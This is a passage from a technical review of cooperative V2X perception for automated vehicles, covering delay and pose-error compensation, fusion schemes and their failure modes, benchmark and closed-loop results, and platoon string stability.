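How serious a position error looks depends on the pass criterion. In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2025) simulated connected cars on a 5 km stretch of highway. Raising the standard deviation of the satellite positioning error from 0.5 m to 2 m reduced the share of vehicles known to the ego vehicle by only about 2%, but a vehicle counted as known if its estimated position was within 5 m of the true one. A sideways error of 2 m passes that test even though it puts the vehicle in the wrong lane or across a lane marking. For vehicles within 50 m, the position error grew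 as more cars sent data.

### Extrapolating motion

The simplest correction for delay moves each object forward along its last known velocity: new position = old position + velocity × age. For a car moving at a steady 15 m/s and data 300 ms old, this removes a 4.5 m shift.

The prediction fails when the motion changes. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it travels ½ × 8 × 0.3² = 0.36 m less than predicted in 300 ms, and 1 m less in 500 ms. The velocity is usually out of date too. If the sender computes it from positions over the last half second, it lags by a quarter of a second, which adds an error of 2 m/s under this braking. The position error at 500 ms is then 2 m and the IoU is 0.38. The error is also in the dangerous direction, because a braking car ahead appears 2 m further away than it is.

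Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) use constant-velocity extrapolation in *CoAnchor* and acknowledge that it may not suffice for longer delays or sharply changing motion. Models that include acceleration and turning help only after a manoeuvre's first moments, once it shows in the data. A pedestrian who has just come into view has no track from which to compute a velocity. Extrapolation also depends on the correct age of the data, so any clock offset carries over into the predicted position.

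### Matching objects that both agents see

If the car and the sender detect the same three parked cars, the car can shift and rotate the sender's data until the two sets of bounding boxes line up. The same correction then applies to the pedestrian, whom only the sender detects.

Lu and colleagues' method, CoAlign, corrects pose errors by optimisation. Each agent sends its detected boxes with an estimate of their uncertainty. The car groups boxes that seem to belong to the same object. It then keeps its own pose fixed and adjusts the other agents' poses and the objects' positions to minimise the disagreement, giving less weight to uncertain boxes. In their experiments, this cut the median relative pose error by 75%. The method needs no training on true poses.

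The method needs enough shared objects to match, so it cannot work on an empty street. A single box gives a poor estimate of rotation, because a 2-degree error in its detected heading shifts an object 50 m away by 1.7 m. Two objects some distance apart give a much better estimate. Li and colleagues skip a further round of correction when fewer than three matches remain.

A wrong match is worse than no match. In a scene from Li and colleagues, one mismatched pair of cars pulls the whole alignment off, and removing that pair visibly improves it. Delay causes a related error. If the sender's data are 100 ms old and all the shared cars are driving north at 15 m/s, their boxes are 1.5 m too far south. The optimiser corrects this as if it were a pose error and moves everything north, including the stationary objects.

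Li and colleagues measured how delay and pose noise affect detection on V2V4Real, a set of recordings from two real cars. With a delay of 100 ms and no added pose noise, TraF-Align, a method that compensates for delay, scored an AP@0.5 of 0.788. Running CoAlign before TraF-Align lowered the score to 0.732. With added pose noise of 0.6 m and 0.6 degrees, the combination scored 0.607, below the 0.622 that the car scored using only its own sensors.

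Matching detected objects can even replace satellite positioning and timing. *Robust Collaborative Perception without External Localization and Clock Devices* (2024) presents a method that finds the agents' relative pose and time difference by comparing the distances between objects, which are the same from every viewpoint. The agents must be close enough for their fields of view to overlap, and the scene must keep changing. Among parked cars, the distances stay constant, so the method cannot find the time difference.

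### Learned compensation

Intermediate fusion combines grids of features seen from above, not finished boxes, so correcting for old data means moving the features. *Asynchrony-Robust Collaborative Perception via Bird's Eye View Flow* (2023) trains a network to estimate a motion vector for each grid cell and moves old features to where their objects should be now. If a vector is wrong, the method moves accurate features to the wrong place.

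In *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception*, Yazgan, Abouelazm and Zöllner (2026) first correct the old features for the sender's known movement, which puts stationary objects in the right place. A network then uses the last four frames to add a limited correction where a detector has found likely objects. They tested this on DAIR-V2X, real recordings from a car and roadside sensors, with irregular delays averaging 300 ms. The movement correction alone gave an AP@0.7 of 0.622, and the full method gave 0.640. Using the true current features for the second correction, which no real system could do, gave 0.660. The network therefore achieved slightly less than half of the gain from a perfect correction.

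### Scores against delay and pose error

Yazgan and colleagues also tested their method and others at several delays on DAIR-V2X and on OPV2V, a simulated dataset of connected cars. In the rows below, the DAIR-V2X delays are fixed, while the OPV2V delays are irregular and given as averages.

| AP@0.7 | No delay | 100 ms | 300 ms | 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR-V2X, LRCP | 0.669 | 0.664 | 0.652 | 0.603 |
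| DAIR-V2X, Yazgan and colleagues | 0.664 | 0.654 | 0.640 | 0.635 |
| OPV2V, Where2comm | 0.786 | – | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| OPV2V, Yazgan and colleagues | 0.835 | – | 0.818 | 0.799 |

LRCP compensates for delay, while plain Where2comm does not. By the IoU arithmetic, a car at 15 m/s misses the 0.7 threshold after 53 ms, but the curves are much flatter than that suggests. This is partly because of compensation and partly because AP also counts parked and waiting cars, which delay does not shift, and cars that the ego vehicle sees for itself. A separate score for moving objects that only the sender can see would be more informative. *GT-Space* (2026) explains that OPV2V has ten frames a second, so its delays come in multiples of 100 ms, and the curves therefore have no point at 50 ms.

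Lu and colleagues tested pose error by adding noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.6 m in position and 0.6 degrees in heading. The AP@0.5 of F-Cooper, an early method without protection against pose error, fell from 0.834 to 0.604 on OPV2V but only from 0.734 to 0.692 on DAIR-V2X, so the effect of the same noise can depend on the dataset. Yazgan and colleagues combined noise with the 300 ms irregular delay on DAIR-V2X, and their method's AP@0.7 fell from 0.640 to 0.589 at 0.5 m and 0.5 degrees.

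Early fusion loses the most accuracy. *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that it lost 70.5% of its AP@0.5 at a position noise of 0.6 m. The survey also found heading error generally less harmful than position error. In *DATA* (2025), existing methods likewise lost over 30% of their AP@0.7 at a position error of 0.6 m, compared with over 9% at a heading error of 1 degree. However, a 1-degree error moves an object by 0.6 m at a distance of 34 m and farther beyond that, so heading error could be more harmful than position error on a fast road, where distant objects matter most.

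Li and colleagues combined the two errors on V2V4Real. The car alone scored an AP@0.5 of 0.622 with TraF-Align's detector and 0.599 with CoAnchor's.

| AP@0.5 on V2V4Real | No added error | 100 ms, 0.9 m, 0.9° | 200 ms, 0.6 m, 0.6° | 300 ms, 0.3 m, 0.3° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2X-ViT | 0.783 | 0.519 | 0.538 | 0.598 |
| CoAlign | 0.726 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.583 |
| CoAnchor | 0.777 | 0.678 | 0.670 | 0.667 |

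V2X-ViT scores best without added error, but in all three harder settings it scores lower than a car using only its own sensors. CoAnchor, which checks each matched object against the car's current sensor data before using it, stays above that sensor-only score. CoAnchor's designers ran this comparison and chose the settings.

### Errors that last and errors that change every frame

A car driving between tall buildings may have roughly the same position error for many seconds, and a badly surveyed roadside unit has the same error every day. The benchmarks test random noise instead. *GeoScaffold* draws a new error for each frame and each sender, and leaves the receiver's pose exact. Li et al. and Yazgan et al. also draw Gaussian noise, and neither describes an error that persists between frames.

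AP is nearly the same whether a position error lasts a whole drive or is redrawn every frame. Suppose the sideways error has a standard deviation of 0.6 m. It then has a 32% chance of exceeding 0.6 m, which is enough to lose a match at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Redrawing the error every frame makes about a third of the frames in every drive bad, while a lasting error makes about a third of the drives bad from start to finish. The average over many drives is the same, but the chance that ten given consecutive frames are all bad is 32% with a lasting error and about 1 in 100,000 (0.32¹⁰) with a redrawn one.

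Redrawing the noise every frame also favors some methods over others. Averaging ten frames reduces a redrawn error of 0.6 m to 0.19 m but does not reduce a lasting one, so a system that tracks objects over time looks more robust on the benchmark than it would be on the road. Slow calibration, which estimates a sender's offset from shared objects over several seconds, could remove a lasting error but does not help with noise that changes ten times a second. Testers can cover both cases with little extra work by drawing one error per recorded sequence in a second run and reporting the worst sequences as well as the average.

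## How fusing shared sensor data goes wrong

After a car aligns the roadside unit's data with its own, it has to merge the two into one picture of the street. Merging can cause errors even when every message arrives promptly and is aligned correctly. The software can drop a pedestrian whom the unit detected clearly, or record one parked car as two. The likely errors depend on what the agents share.

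### Early fusion

With early fusion, the ego vehicle adds the other agents' lidar points to its own and runs a single detector on the combined points. This helps when each agent has too few points on an object to detect it alone. For example, the car's lidar might get three points from the pedestrian's head, above the van's bonnet, while the roadside unit's lidar gets six from their legs. The nine points together may be enough for a detection.

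Sharing raw lidar data takes a lot of bandwidth. A sweep of 100,000 points, with 16 bytes for each point's coordinates and brightness, takes 1.6 MB, so one sender transmitting ten sweeps a second needs 128 Mbit/s.

The typical failure is a distorted shape. If the sender's position is 0.6 m off, a parked car appears in the combined data with two rear ends 0.6 m apart. A detector not trained on such shapes may report one overlong box, two boxes, or none. Zhang and colleagues point out that the agents' point clouds also differ in density, which makes them harder to align. If the software pools the points without recording which sender each came from, it can't later correct the result by removing the faulty sender's points.

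### Intermediate fusion

In intermediate fusion, each cell of an agent's feature grid holds a list of numbers describing what the sensors found there. The ego vehicle merges the grids and runs the rest of the detection network on the result.

Features can take more space than raw data. A grid of 256 by 128 cells with 64 four-byte numbers in each cell takes 8.4 MB, five times as much as the lidar sweep above. Designers therefore compress the grid or leave out cells. *Towards Collaborative Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes CoDriving, a driving system that ranks cells by multiplying the sender's confidence that a cell contains an object by the cell's closeness to the receiver's planned route. Sending the top 1% of cells in the example grid takes 84 kB. But closeness falls off as a bell curve, so a pedestrian two standard deviations from the route gets only 0.14 times the weight of one on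 it, even if they are walking towards the route.

In tests for *CooperScene* (2026), cars sent such data over real C-V2X radios in 2,100-byte packets, one per millisecond. Every model needed more than 100 ms to deliver one frame, so the data arrived out of date and detection did not improve significantly. Hao, Yu and colleagues also warn, in *Research Challenges and Progress in the End-to-End V2X Cooperative Autonomous Driving Competition*, that full feature grids quickly exhaust the bandwidth. In the contest they ran in 2025, the winning entry for detection and tracking sent one box and one list of features per object instead of a grid.

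The rule for merging the grids matters too. F-Cooper keeps the largest of the agents' values for each number in a cell. This tends to preserve objects that only one agent sees, but also phantom objects that only one agent reports. CoDriving uses attention, which weights each agent's features by their similarity to the ego vehicle's own. If the similarity scores for a cell are 4 for the ego vehicle's features and 1 for the roadside unit's, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05. This protects the ego vehicle from a faulty sender, but it can also suppress a correct report of something the vehicle can't see.

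### Late fusion

In *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve*, Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026) explain that ETSI and SAE chose to share object lists, and therefore to use late fusion, in their cooperative perception standards because sending raw data and features would strain the limited radio spectrum. A list of 30 objects at 40 bytes each takes 1.2 kB, which fits in one packet.

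Each entry has a covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain the object's position and speed are. After alignment, the ego vehicle works out which entries describe the same object. The greedy method that Mohammadisarab and colleagues adapted measures the distance between every pair of entries and groups the closest pairs first, but never puts two entries from the same sensor in one group. The software then merges each group into one object.

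Simpler systems compare the bounding boxes that the car and the roadside unit put around objects. In *Enhanced Cooperative Perception Through Asynchronous Vehicle to Infrastructure Framework with Delay Mitigation* (2025), the car removes the roadside unit's box if it overlaps one of the car's own, and otherwise keeps it. The method still works when no messages arrive. But if the unit's box for a pedestrian 0.5 m wide is 0.6 m too far to the side, the two boxes don't overlap and the car reports two pedestrians.

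Late fusion also loses weak evidence, because each detector discards its uncertain detections before sending. Neither agent would report a pedestrian with three lidar points in one view and six in the other. *Scalable Edge-assisted Fusion and Path Prediction for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found in closed-loop tests that late fusion was fast but missed threats behind obstructions. Fusing features could detect these threats, but the features became stale under heavy load.

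The sizes in this table come from the examples above, and the sending times assume the packet rate in the *CooperScene* tests.

| Scheme | Data per frame | Sending time | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.6 MB | 0.8 s | Distorted or doubled shapes |
| Intermediate, whole grid | 8.4 MB | 4 s | Stale features |
| Intermediate, 1% of cells | 84 kB | 40 ms | Suppressed or unselected objects |
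| Late | 1.2 kB | 1 ms | Duplicates, and objects that no agent detects alone |

### Objects that only one agent sees

Cooperation is mainly meant to detect road users the car can't see, such as a pedestrian behind a van, but these are also hard cases for fusion. The van blocks the car's sensors, so their failure to detect anyone there isn't evidence that the space is empty. If the software averages the roadside unit's confidence of 0.9 with the car's 0, the result is 0.45, and a cut-off of 0.5 removes the pedestrian. To avoid this, the fusion software needs to know which areas each agent can see as well as what each agent detected.

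The car could also use the sender's record to decide how far to trust it. *A Subjective-Logic-based Reliability Estimation Mechanism for Cooperative Information* (2019) proposes comparing the car's object list with the roadside unit's where their views overlap. A match raises the car's trust in the unit, and an object that only the car detects there lowers it sharply. But the overlap is usually small, often at the edge of the car's view, and objects may cross it quickly, so the car has few chances to check a unit before needing to rely on it.

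In *CoSel*, Li, Que and colleagues (2026) tested this case in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They staged 72 short scenarios beside a roadside unit, most of them with pedestrians who step into the road. They then removed every pedestrian from the car's own camera images and lidar data, so that only the unit could report them. The number of scenarios in which CoDriving had a collision rose from 19 to 32. This test is harsher than hiding pedestrians behind a parked van, because the car's own data make the road look empty, and none of the systems had been trained on such data.

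Training data may explain part of the weakness. In the recordings that Li, Que and colleagues used, 97.7% of the 7,158 causes of braking were visible to the car. None was a road user ahead whom only the roadside unit could see. A planner that learns to imitate such driving has almost no examples of when to act on information from outside the car.

*Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026) recommends scoring fully visible, partly visible and invisible objects separately so that AP doesn't hide this weakness. It also describes a measure that counts only objects the ego vehicle can't see but a cooperating agent can.

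### One observation counted twice

Suppose the roadside unit reports the pedestrian to two other cars. Each adds the pedestrian to its own object list and broadcasts the list. The ego vehicle now has three reports, all based on the roadside unit's single observation. Mohammadisarab and colleagues point out that received entries may already result from the sender's own fusion, so how much they depend on each other is unknown at the receiver.

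If two estimates are independent, the fused covariance P follows from P⁻¹ = P_A⁻¹ + P_B⁻¹. Three reports with a standard deviation of 1 m would then give a fused value of 0.58 m. If they all come from one observation, the true value is still 1 m. Covariance intersection avoids this overconfidence by using

P⁻¹ = ω P_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P_B⁻¹

where the software chooses ω between 0 and 1 to make the fused uncertainty as small as possible. Two equally uncertain copies then give the same uncertainty as one. The drawback is that two truly independent reports with equal covariances also count as one. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends the method for merging a neighbouring vehicle's tracks with the car's own.

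Covariance intersection corrects the uncertainty about an object's position but not the confidence that the object exists. If a car assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of three reports from the same camera and treats them as independent, it calculates a probability of 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973 that the object exists, although only one camera detected it. A false object can also circulate between cars. If car A reports an object that isn't there and car B rebroadcasts it, car A can take the broadcast as confirmation after its own detector has corrected the mistake. Senders can prevent this by listing only what their own sensors detect, or by attaching the original source and measurement time to each entry.

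### Phantom objects

A phantom, or ghost, is a reported object that doesn't exist. A detector can produce one by itself, and fusion can create more by failing to group reports of the same vehicle. If the ego vehicle receives three reports on each of 20 vehicles and 5% of the reports fail to join the right group, it has three phantoms at any moment. Phantoms can increase as more cars get V2X radios, because each additional sender adds reports.

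In a highway simulation used to study satellite positioning error, Mohammadisarab and colleagues found that cooperation detected more of the real vehicles but also produced phantom ones, even with accurate V2X data. Noisier data made phantoms more common.

In the 2026 study, where half the vehicles were connected, a car with accurate sensors had information on about 71% of the vehicles within 50 m on its own. With error-free cooperation, it had information on about 98%, at any distance. Under severe sensor noise, with a standard deviation of 5 m at 100 m, the two figures fell to about 50% and 75%. The percentages include only real vehicles, so a car could score 98% and still brake for a vehicle that isn't there.

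Some phantom vehicles are duplicates of the agents themselves. A sender's lidar may hit its own bonnet, and if the sender doesn't remove those points, it can report another car at its own position. The ego vehicle must also recognise its own entry in the object lists it receives. Suppose a roadside unit correctly reports the ego vehicle, a car 4.5 m long, but the car's satellite position is 5 m too far back. The car deletes boxes that overlap its own, but this one appears half a metre in front of it. When the car brakes to open a gap, the phantom slows by the same amount, so the gap never opens and the car may slow to a standstill. A test with one car and one roadside unit on an otherwise empty road would reveal this fault.

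### Agents that join, leave or differ

If the roadside unit drops out of range while the pedestrian is still behind the van, the car needs a rule for how long to keep the pedestrian's last reported position. If it deletes the position at once, it may speed up towards someone who is about to step out. If it keeps the position unchanged for five seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s may be 7.5 m away by then. A safer design enlarges the area where the pedestrian might be and clears it only when a sensor can detect that it is empty.

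When an agent joins, new objects appear suddenly, and the software may briefly mistake an object it already tracks for a new one. Testers should therefore connect and disconnect the agent at many points in a manoeuvre. An agent that sends ten messages a second could send its last one at any of 40 moments in a four-second turn. Hao and colleagues found that most cooperative driving methods still assume an ideal channel or a fixed delay, and that few contest entries adapted to a degraded connection.

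Agents may also have different sensors or software. Intermediate fusion is the most sensitive to this, because a network's features have no fixed meaning. After retraining, the 17th number in each grid cell may stand for something else, but the grid will still pass every format check. Hao and colleagues note that no standard protocol exists for representing and fusing shared features. Object lists have standard formats, but detections with a confidence of 0.6 may be right 90% of the time from one company's detector and 40% of the time from another's. Tests should therefore pair the ego vehicle with older and newer versions of the senders' software.

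### The six error patterns of Guo and colleagues

*When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classifies fusion errors by comparing what a vehicle detects in a scene with and without cooperation. Misleading errors are cases in which cooperation spoils a correct result, and miscorrected errors are those in which it fails to repair a wrong one. Each group contains three kinds of error, which the table lists by abbreviation with plainer names.

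| Result with cooperation | Vehicle alone was right | Vehicle alone was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No box overlaps the real object | Lost object (LCME) | Unrepaired miss (CCME) |
| A box overlaps it, but with an IoU of at most 0.5 | Spoiled position (LCLE) | Unrepaired position (CCLE) |
| A box overlaps no real object | New phantom (LADE) | Unrepaired phantom (CADE) |

In symbols, a system loses an object if

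∃ b ∈ B_T : D_E(b) ∧ ∀ c ∈ B_CP : IoU(b, c) = 0

B_T is the set of true boxes, and B_CP is the set of boxes that the system reports with cooperation. D_E(b) means that the ego vehicle alone detects the object b. The condition holds when the ego vehicle detects a real object alone, but no reported box overlaps that object when the vehicle cooperates. Replacing D_E(b) with "not D_E(b)" gives the definition of an unrepaired miss.

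Two definitions cover more cases than their names suggest. Unrepaired misses include objects that no cooperating agent could see. Spoiled positions include any object that some box overlaps poorly. If the system reports a car correctly but adds a displaced duplicate that partly overlaps it, the car counts as a spoiled position.

### Results on recorded data

Guo and colleagues first tested six systems on OPV2V, the simulated dataset of connected cars. They gave the agents lidar, cameras or a mixture, and counted a detection as correct if its IoU exceeded 0.5. The early-fusion system had no camera version because the researchers knew of no way to pool images from different agents directly.

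| AP | Lidar | Mixed | Cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 0.96 | – | – |
| Late fusion | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| V2X-ViT | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| AttFusion | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| DiscoNet | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| F-Cooper | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

The last four systems use intermediate fusion. When all agents had the same kind of sensor, cooperation outperformed a single vehicle. With mixed sensors, cooperation outperformed a single vehicle with cameras, but only some of the systems outperformed one with lidar.

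Early and late fusion both had an average precision (AP) of 0.96 with lidar, but late fusion added an average of 1.1 new phantom objects per frame, while early fusion added none. With cameras, late fusion had the best AP but also the most new phantoms, at 2.5 per frame. AP penalises phantoms lightly if their confidence is lower than that of the real objects, but a car may still brake for them.

In most set-ups, the systems left an existing error uncorrected more often than they made a correct result wrong. Misplaced bounding boxes were the most common problem, 122% more frequent than missed objects and 39% more frequent than detections of objects that weren't there.

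On V2XSet, another simulated dataset, the researchers used lidar to compare cooperation with one other vehicle (V2V) and with one roadside unit (V2I). According to *v2x empirical*, the study's supplementary website, V2V had a higher AP than V2I by 3.4% with intermediate fusion and by 4.8% with late fusion, but V2I was ahead by 3.4% with early fusion. Guo and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a roadside unit's view from above is harder to combine with a car's features and that its sensors may have a higher resolution. Both kinds of cooperation outperformed the vehicle alone, and errors increased with distance.

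### Results in simulated driving

For the closed-loop tests, Guo and colleagues ran four of the systems in a simulated car in CARLA, using V2Xverse, the test platform that *Towards Collaborative Autonomous Driving* introduced. The platform placed a new roadside unit 12 m ahead of the car every five seconds, so the car always had a partner to share data with. The researchers then added either a delay of 500 to 1,000 ms or a pose error of up to 0.6 m along each axis and 0.6 degrees in heading.

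The driving score is the share of the route the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as a collision. The collision rate is the share of routes with a collision.

| System | Score: normal | Delay | Pose error | Collision rate: normal | Delay | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle alone | 69.1 | – | – | 36.8% | – | – |
| Early fusion | 77.1 | 72.9 | 64.2 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 42.1% |
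| Late fusion | 78.9 | 71.2 | 74.3 | 26.3% | 36.8% | 31.6% |
| F-Cooper | 75.9 | 71.2 | 62.5 | 31.6% | 31.6% | 42.1% |
| V2X-ViT | 81.0 | 65.1 | 77.2 | 26.3% | 42.1% | 26.3% |

With good communication, all four systems scored higher than the vehicle using only its own sensors. With a disturbance, three of the eight results were worse than the vehicle alone: V2X-ViT with delay, and early fusion and F-Cooper with pose error. In one collision, pose error shifted the bounding box of a hidden pedestrian, and the car didn't slow down in time.

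The researchers also looked for a link between errors and violations, which they defined as collisions, leaving the road and failing to finish the route. They counted how often each error pattern occurred in the last ten seconds of a run and used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a violation change with each additional error. An odds ratio of 1.169 means that one more error multiplies the odds by 1.169, so ten more multiply them by about 4.8.

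| Condition | Error pattern | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Unrepaired position | 1.019 | 0.047 |
| Delay | Spoiled position | 1.137 | 0.024 |
| Delay | Unrepaired miss | 1.015 | 0.023 |
| Delay | Unrepaired phantom | 1.037 | 0.016 |
| Pose error | Spoiled position | 1.169 | 0.014 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that spoiled positions contributed most to violations when communication was poor. But their odds ratios are for single errors, and some errors are much more frequent than others. With delay, late-fusion runs that ended in a violation averaged 64.7 more unrepaired misses than the other runs, but only 1.3 more spoiled positions. Using the estimated ratios, the extra misses multiply the odds of a violation by about 2.6, and the extra spoiled positions by about 1.2. For early fusion, spoiled positions have the larger effect.

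The regression doesn't show that the errors caused the violations. On a crowded street, a detector has more chances to make errors and a car has more things to hit, and the researchers describe no correction for the amount of traffic. They also tested six patterns in three conditions, so at a threshold of 0.05, about one of the 18 tests would look significant by chance. The result for normal driving, at p = 0.047, is the weakest of the five.

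### How much the closed-loop results can show

Guo and colleagues started with 32 routes and kept only those that the car drove without a violation when it had perfect perception. They don't state how many remained, and their conclusion mentions 32 test routes. The number was probably 19, because every collision rate in the study is a multiple of one nineteenth. The rates of 26.3%, 31.6%, 36.8% and 42.1% equal 5, 6, 7 and 8 routes out of 19, and no other total up to 32 fits all four. Leaving out the other routes makes it easier to attribute a failure to perception, but it also leaves a small sample.

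Without disturbance, cooperation avoided a collision on one or two routes. Delay increased the number of routes with a collision by three for V2X-ViT and by none for F-Cooper. If delay had no effect and three routes changed their outcome by chance, all three would change in the same direction one time in four. The vehicle alone collided on seven routes, and the three results that were worse each had collisions on eight.

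The driving scores are more detailed but also uncertain. V2X-ViT's average score fell 15.9 points with delay, about the same as if three of the 19 routes had gone from perfect scores to zero. Li, Que and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for score differences on 85 pairs of routes and scenarios, which extended about 8 points either side of the estimate. With 19 routes and similar variation, the margin would be about 17 points, larger than any difference in Guo and colleagues' study. They say they repeated their experiments but report no spread between runs.

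The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than any single figure. All eight scores under disturbance were lower than the normal ones, and collision rates rose in six of the eight cases and fell in none. The cases share the same routes, so they aren't independent, but the pattern makes it likely that the disturbances did harm.

The size of that harm depends on the delays and pose errors tested. *OmniV2X* (2026) uses 100 ms as a typical total for roadside detection and C-V2X transmission, and the trials described earlier measured a few to about 25 ms for direct radio alone. A delay of 500 to 1,000 ms is closer to what a run of lost messages or a very poor network connection would cause, and a car at 50 km/h moves 7 to 14 m in that time. The pose errors were mild compared with the errors of several metres that raw satellite positioning can produce. The study therefore doesn't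 show whether delay or pose error is the greater danger on the road.

### Other closed-loop studies

Two other studies ran the same four kinds of fusion on V2Xverse with good communication. *Towards Collaborative Autonomous Driving* came before Guo and colleagues' work, and the study by Li, Que and colleagues came after it. Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the routes and driving software differed.

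| Driving score | Alone | Early | Late | F-Cooper | V2X-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Collaborative Autonomous Driving* | 33.8 | 59.1 | 52.4 | 44.0 | 39.4 |
| Guo and colleagues | 69.1 | 77.1 | 78.9 | 75.9 | 81.0 |
| Li, Que and colleagues | 55.8 | 56.7 | 63.2 | 50.8 | 52.0 |

V2X-ViT was the best of the four fusion systems in Guo and colleagues' test but the worst in the earlier study. In the 2026 study by Li, Que and colleagues, V2X-ViT and F-Cooper both scored below the vehicle alone, even with ideal communication. That study ran each method once, so the shortfalls of 3.8 and 5.0 points may be due to chance. Still, Guo and colleagues' ranking is unlikely to hold on other routes. Only late fusion beat the vehicle alone by at least seven points in all three studies.

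The earlier study supports their finding on delay. As latency rose to 600 ms, the driving scores of the other cooperative systems fell to the level of a vehicle using only its own sensors. CoDriving stayed above that level, but its designers ran the test. The study also shows that a better score for vehicles can hide a worse one for pedestrians. V2X-ViT raised the AP@0.5 for vehicles from 0.84 to 0.91 but halved it for pedestrians, from 0.24 to 0.12.

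*MDrive* (Coscoy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperative driving in 225 closed-loop scenarios based on US pre-crash categories and real V2X recordings. Cooperating systems generally did better than single vehicles, but sharing perception didn't always improve planning. A vehicle can detect more objects and drive no better if its planner can't respond to them properly.

The results of all these tests depend on the choice of scenarios. *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (2026) criticises simulator studies for their hand-made hazards, light traffic and narrow range of encounters. Such studies can reveal faults, but they can't estimate how many collisions cooperation would prevent on real roads.

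### No worse than alone

Guo and colleagues set a minimum standard that cooperation should not make a vehicle's perception worse than it is alone. To check a driving system against the same standard, testers run it twice in each scene, once with the V2X messages and once without. They should then list the scenes where the system did worse with the messages, because an average can hide them. If cooperation prevents five collisions and causes three new ones, there are two fewer collisions overall, but an engineer still needs to examine the three new ones.

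No useful system can meet the standard in every scene. A car that brakes for pedestrians it can't see will sometimes brake for one who isn't there, which the car alone would not do. A workable standard would require the car to drive as well as it would alone when messages are missing, late or known to be faulty, and better on average when they are good, with a limit on how often it brakes needlessly. *Scalable Edge-assisted Fusion and Path Prediction for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* uses a similar rule for success, requiring the car to avoid a collision, not brake for a phantom and keep at least 60% of its target speed.

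The design of CoSel makes the first part easier to meet. Its planner uses only the car's own sensors and proposes several paths and speeds. A separate step estimates each proposal's chance of avoiding a collision by multiplying one factor for each known road user:

factor = (1 − e) + e × s

where e is the probability that the road user exists and s is the probability that the proposal avoids them if they do. If the roadside unit reports a pedestrian with e = 0.5 and the planner's choice has s = 0.2, the factor is 0.6. The system requires at least 0.7 overall, so it looks for a safer proposal, usually a slower one. A unit that sends nothing adds no factor, and the car chooses on its own evidence.

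CoSel scored 70.7 with the roadside unit's detections and 62.9 without them, a gain with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 15.5 points. In the test with hidden pedestrians, the number of scenarios in which it collided rose from 17 to 19, a much smaller increase than CoDriving's. The design doesn't protect against false reports, because a phantom pedestrian adds a factor just as a real one does. Li, Que and colleagues haven't yet tested it with delay or pose error.

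Showing that a system meets the standard takes far more runs than any of these studies included. Suppose the vehicle alone collides on 30% of difficult routes, and testers want to rule out an increase of five percentage points or more from cooperation. With the usual error limits (5% for a false pass, 20% for a false failure) and separate sets of routes, they need about 1,000 routes with cooperation and 1,000 without. Running both versions on the same routes reduces the number needed, because most routes end the same way in both.

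## How lost messages affect vehicles driving in formation

A platoon is a line of vehicles driving with short gaps between them, which saves fuel by reducing air resistance and lets more vehicles fit on a road. Platoons are the most studied case of driving control that relies on V2X. Each vehicle detects the one ahead with its own radar, unlike the car in the van example, which needs a message to learn about someone it can't see. The vehicle uses the radio to learn what the engine and brakes of the one ahead are doing. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (Chen and Cetinkaya, 2025) mentions ENSEMBLE, a project in which seven large European truck makers ran mixed-brand platoons in nine test campaigns on tracks and public roads.

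### From radar to radio

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) measures the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead with radar or lidar and holds a set gap. Most systems hold a constant time gap, also called time headway, so the distance grows with speed. A time gap of 1.2 s is 30 m at 25 m/s (90 km/h). ACC always reacts late because its sensor can detect a drop in speed only after the vehicle ahead has slowed. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) also uses the acceleration that the vehicle ahead sends by radio, which can arrive before its speed has noticeably changed.

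A common CACC law, of the kind analysed in *Mobility and Safety Benefits of Connectivity in CACC Vehicle Strings* (2020), is

u_i = K_a a_{i−1} − K_v (v_i − v_{i−1}) − K_p (x_i − x_{i−1} + d + h v_i)

Here u_i is the acceleration that vehicle i's controller commands, x, v and a are position, speed and acceleration, and i−1 is the vehicle ahead. The first term feeds in the acceleration received by radio. The second brakes the car when it is closing in on the vehicle ahead. In the third, d is the gap at standstill plus a vehicle length and h is the time gap, so the bracket gives how many metres too close the car is. The gains K_a, K_v and K_p weight the three terms.

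If the vehicle ahead brakes at 6 m/s² and K_a is 0.8, the first term commands 4.8 m/s² of braking as soon as the message arrives. Without the radio link, that term is zero and the control law becomes ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC).

### String stability

A platoon is string stable if disturbances don't grow from one vehicle to the next. In symbols,

|H(jω)| = |X_i(jω) / X_{i−1}(jω)| ≤ 1 for every ω

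where X_i(jω) describes the back-and-forth movement of vehicle i at frequency ω. If the ratio is 1.1 at some frequency, a speed fluctuation of 1 m/s in the lead vehicle grows to 2.6 m/s at the tenth follower (1.1¹⁰). The vehicles at the back then brake hard because the leader braked gently.

Engines and brakes follow a command with a lag, which the usual model describes by a time constant τ. With s = jω, the CACC law above then gives

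H(s) = (K_a s² + K_v s + K_p) / (τ s³ + s² + (K_v + K_p h) s + K_p)

Comparing the sizes of the numerator and the denominator at every frequency shows that, for K_a between 0 and 1, suitable values of K_v and K_p exist only if

h ≥ 2τ / (1 + K_a)

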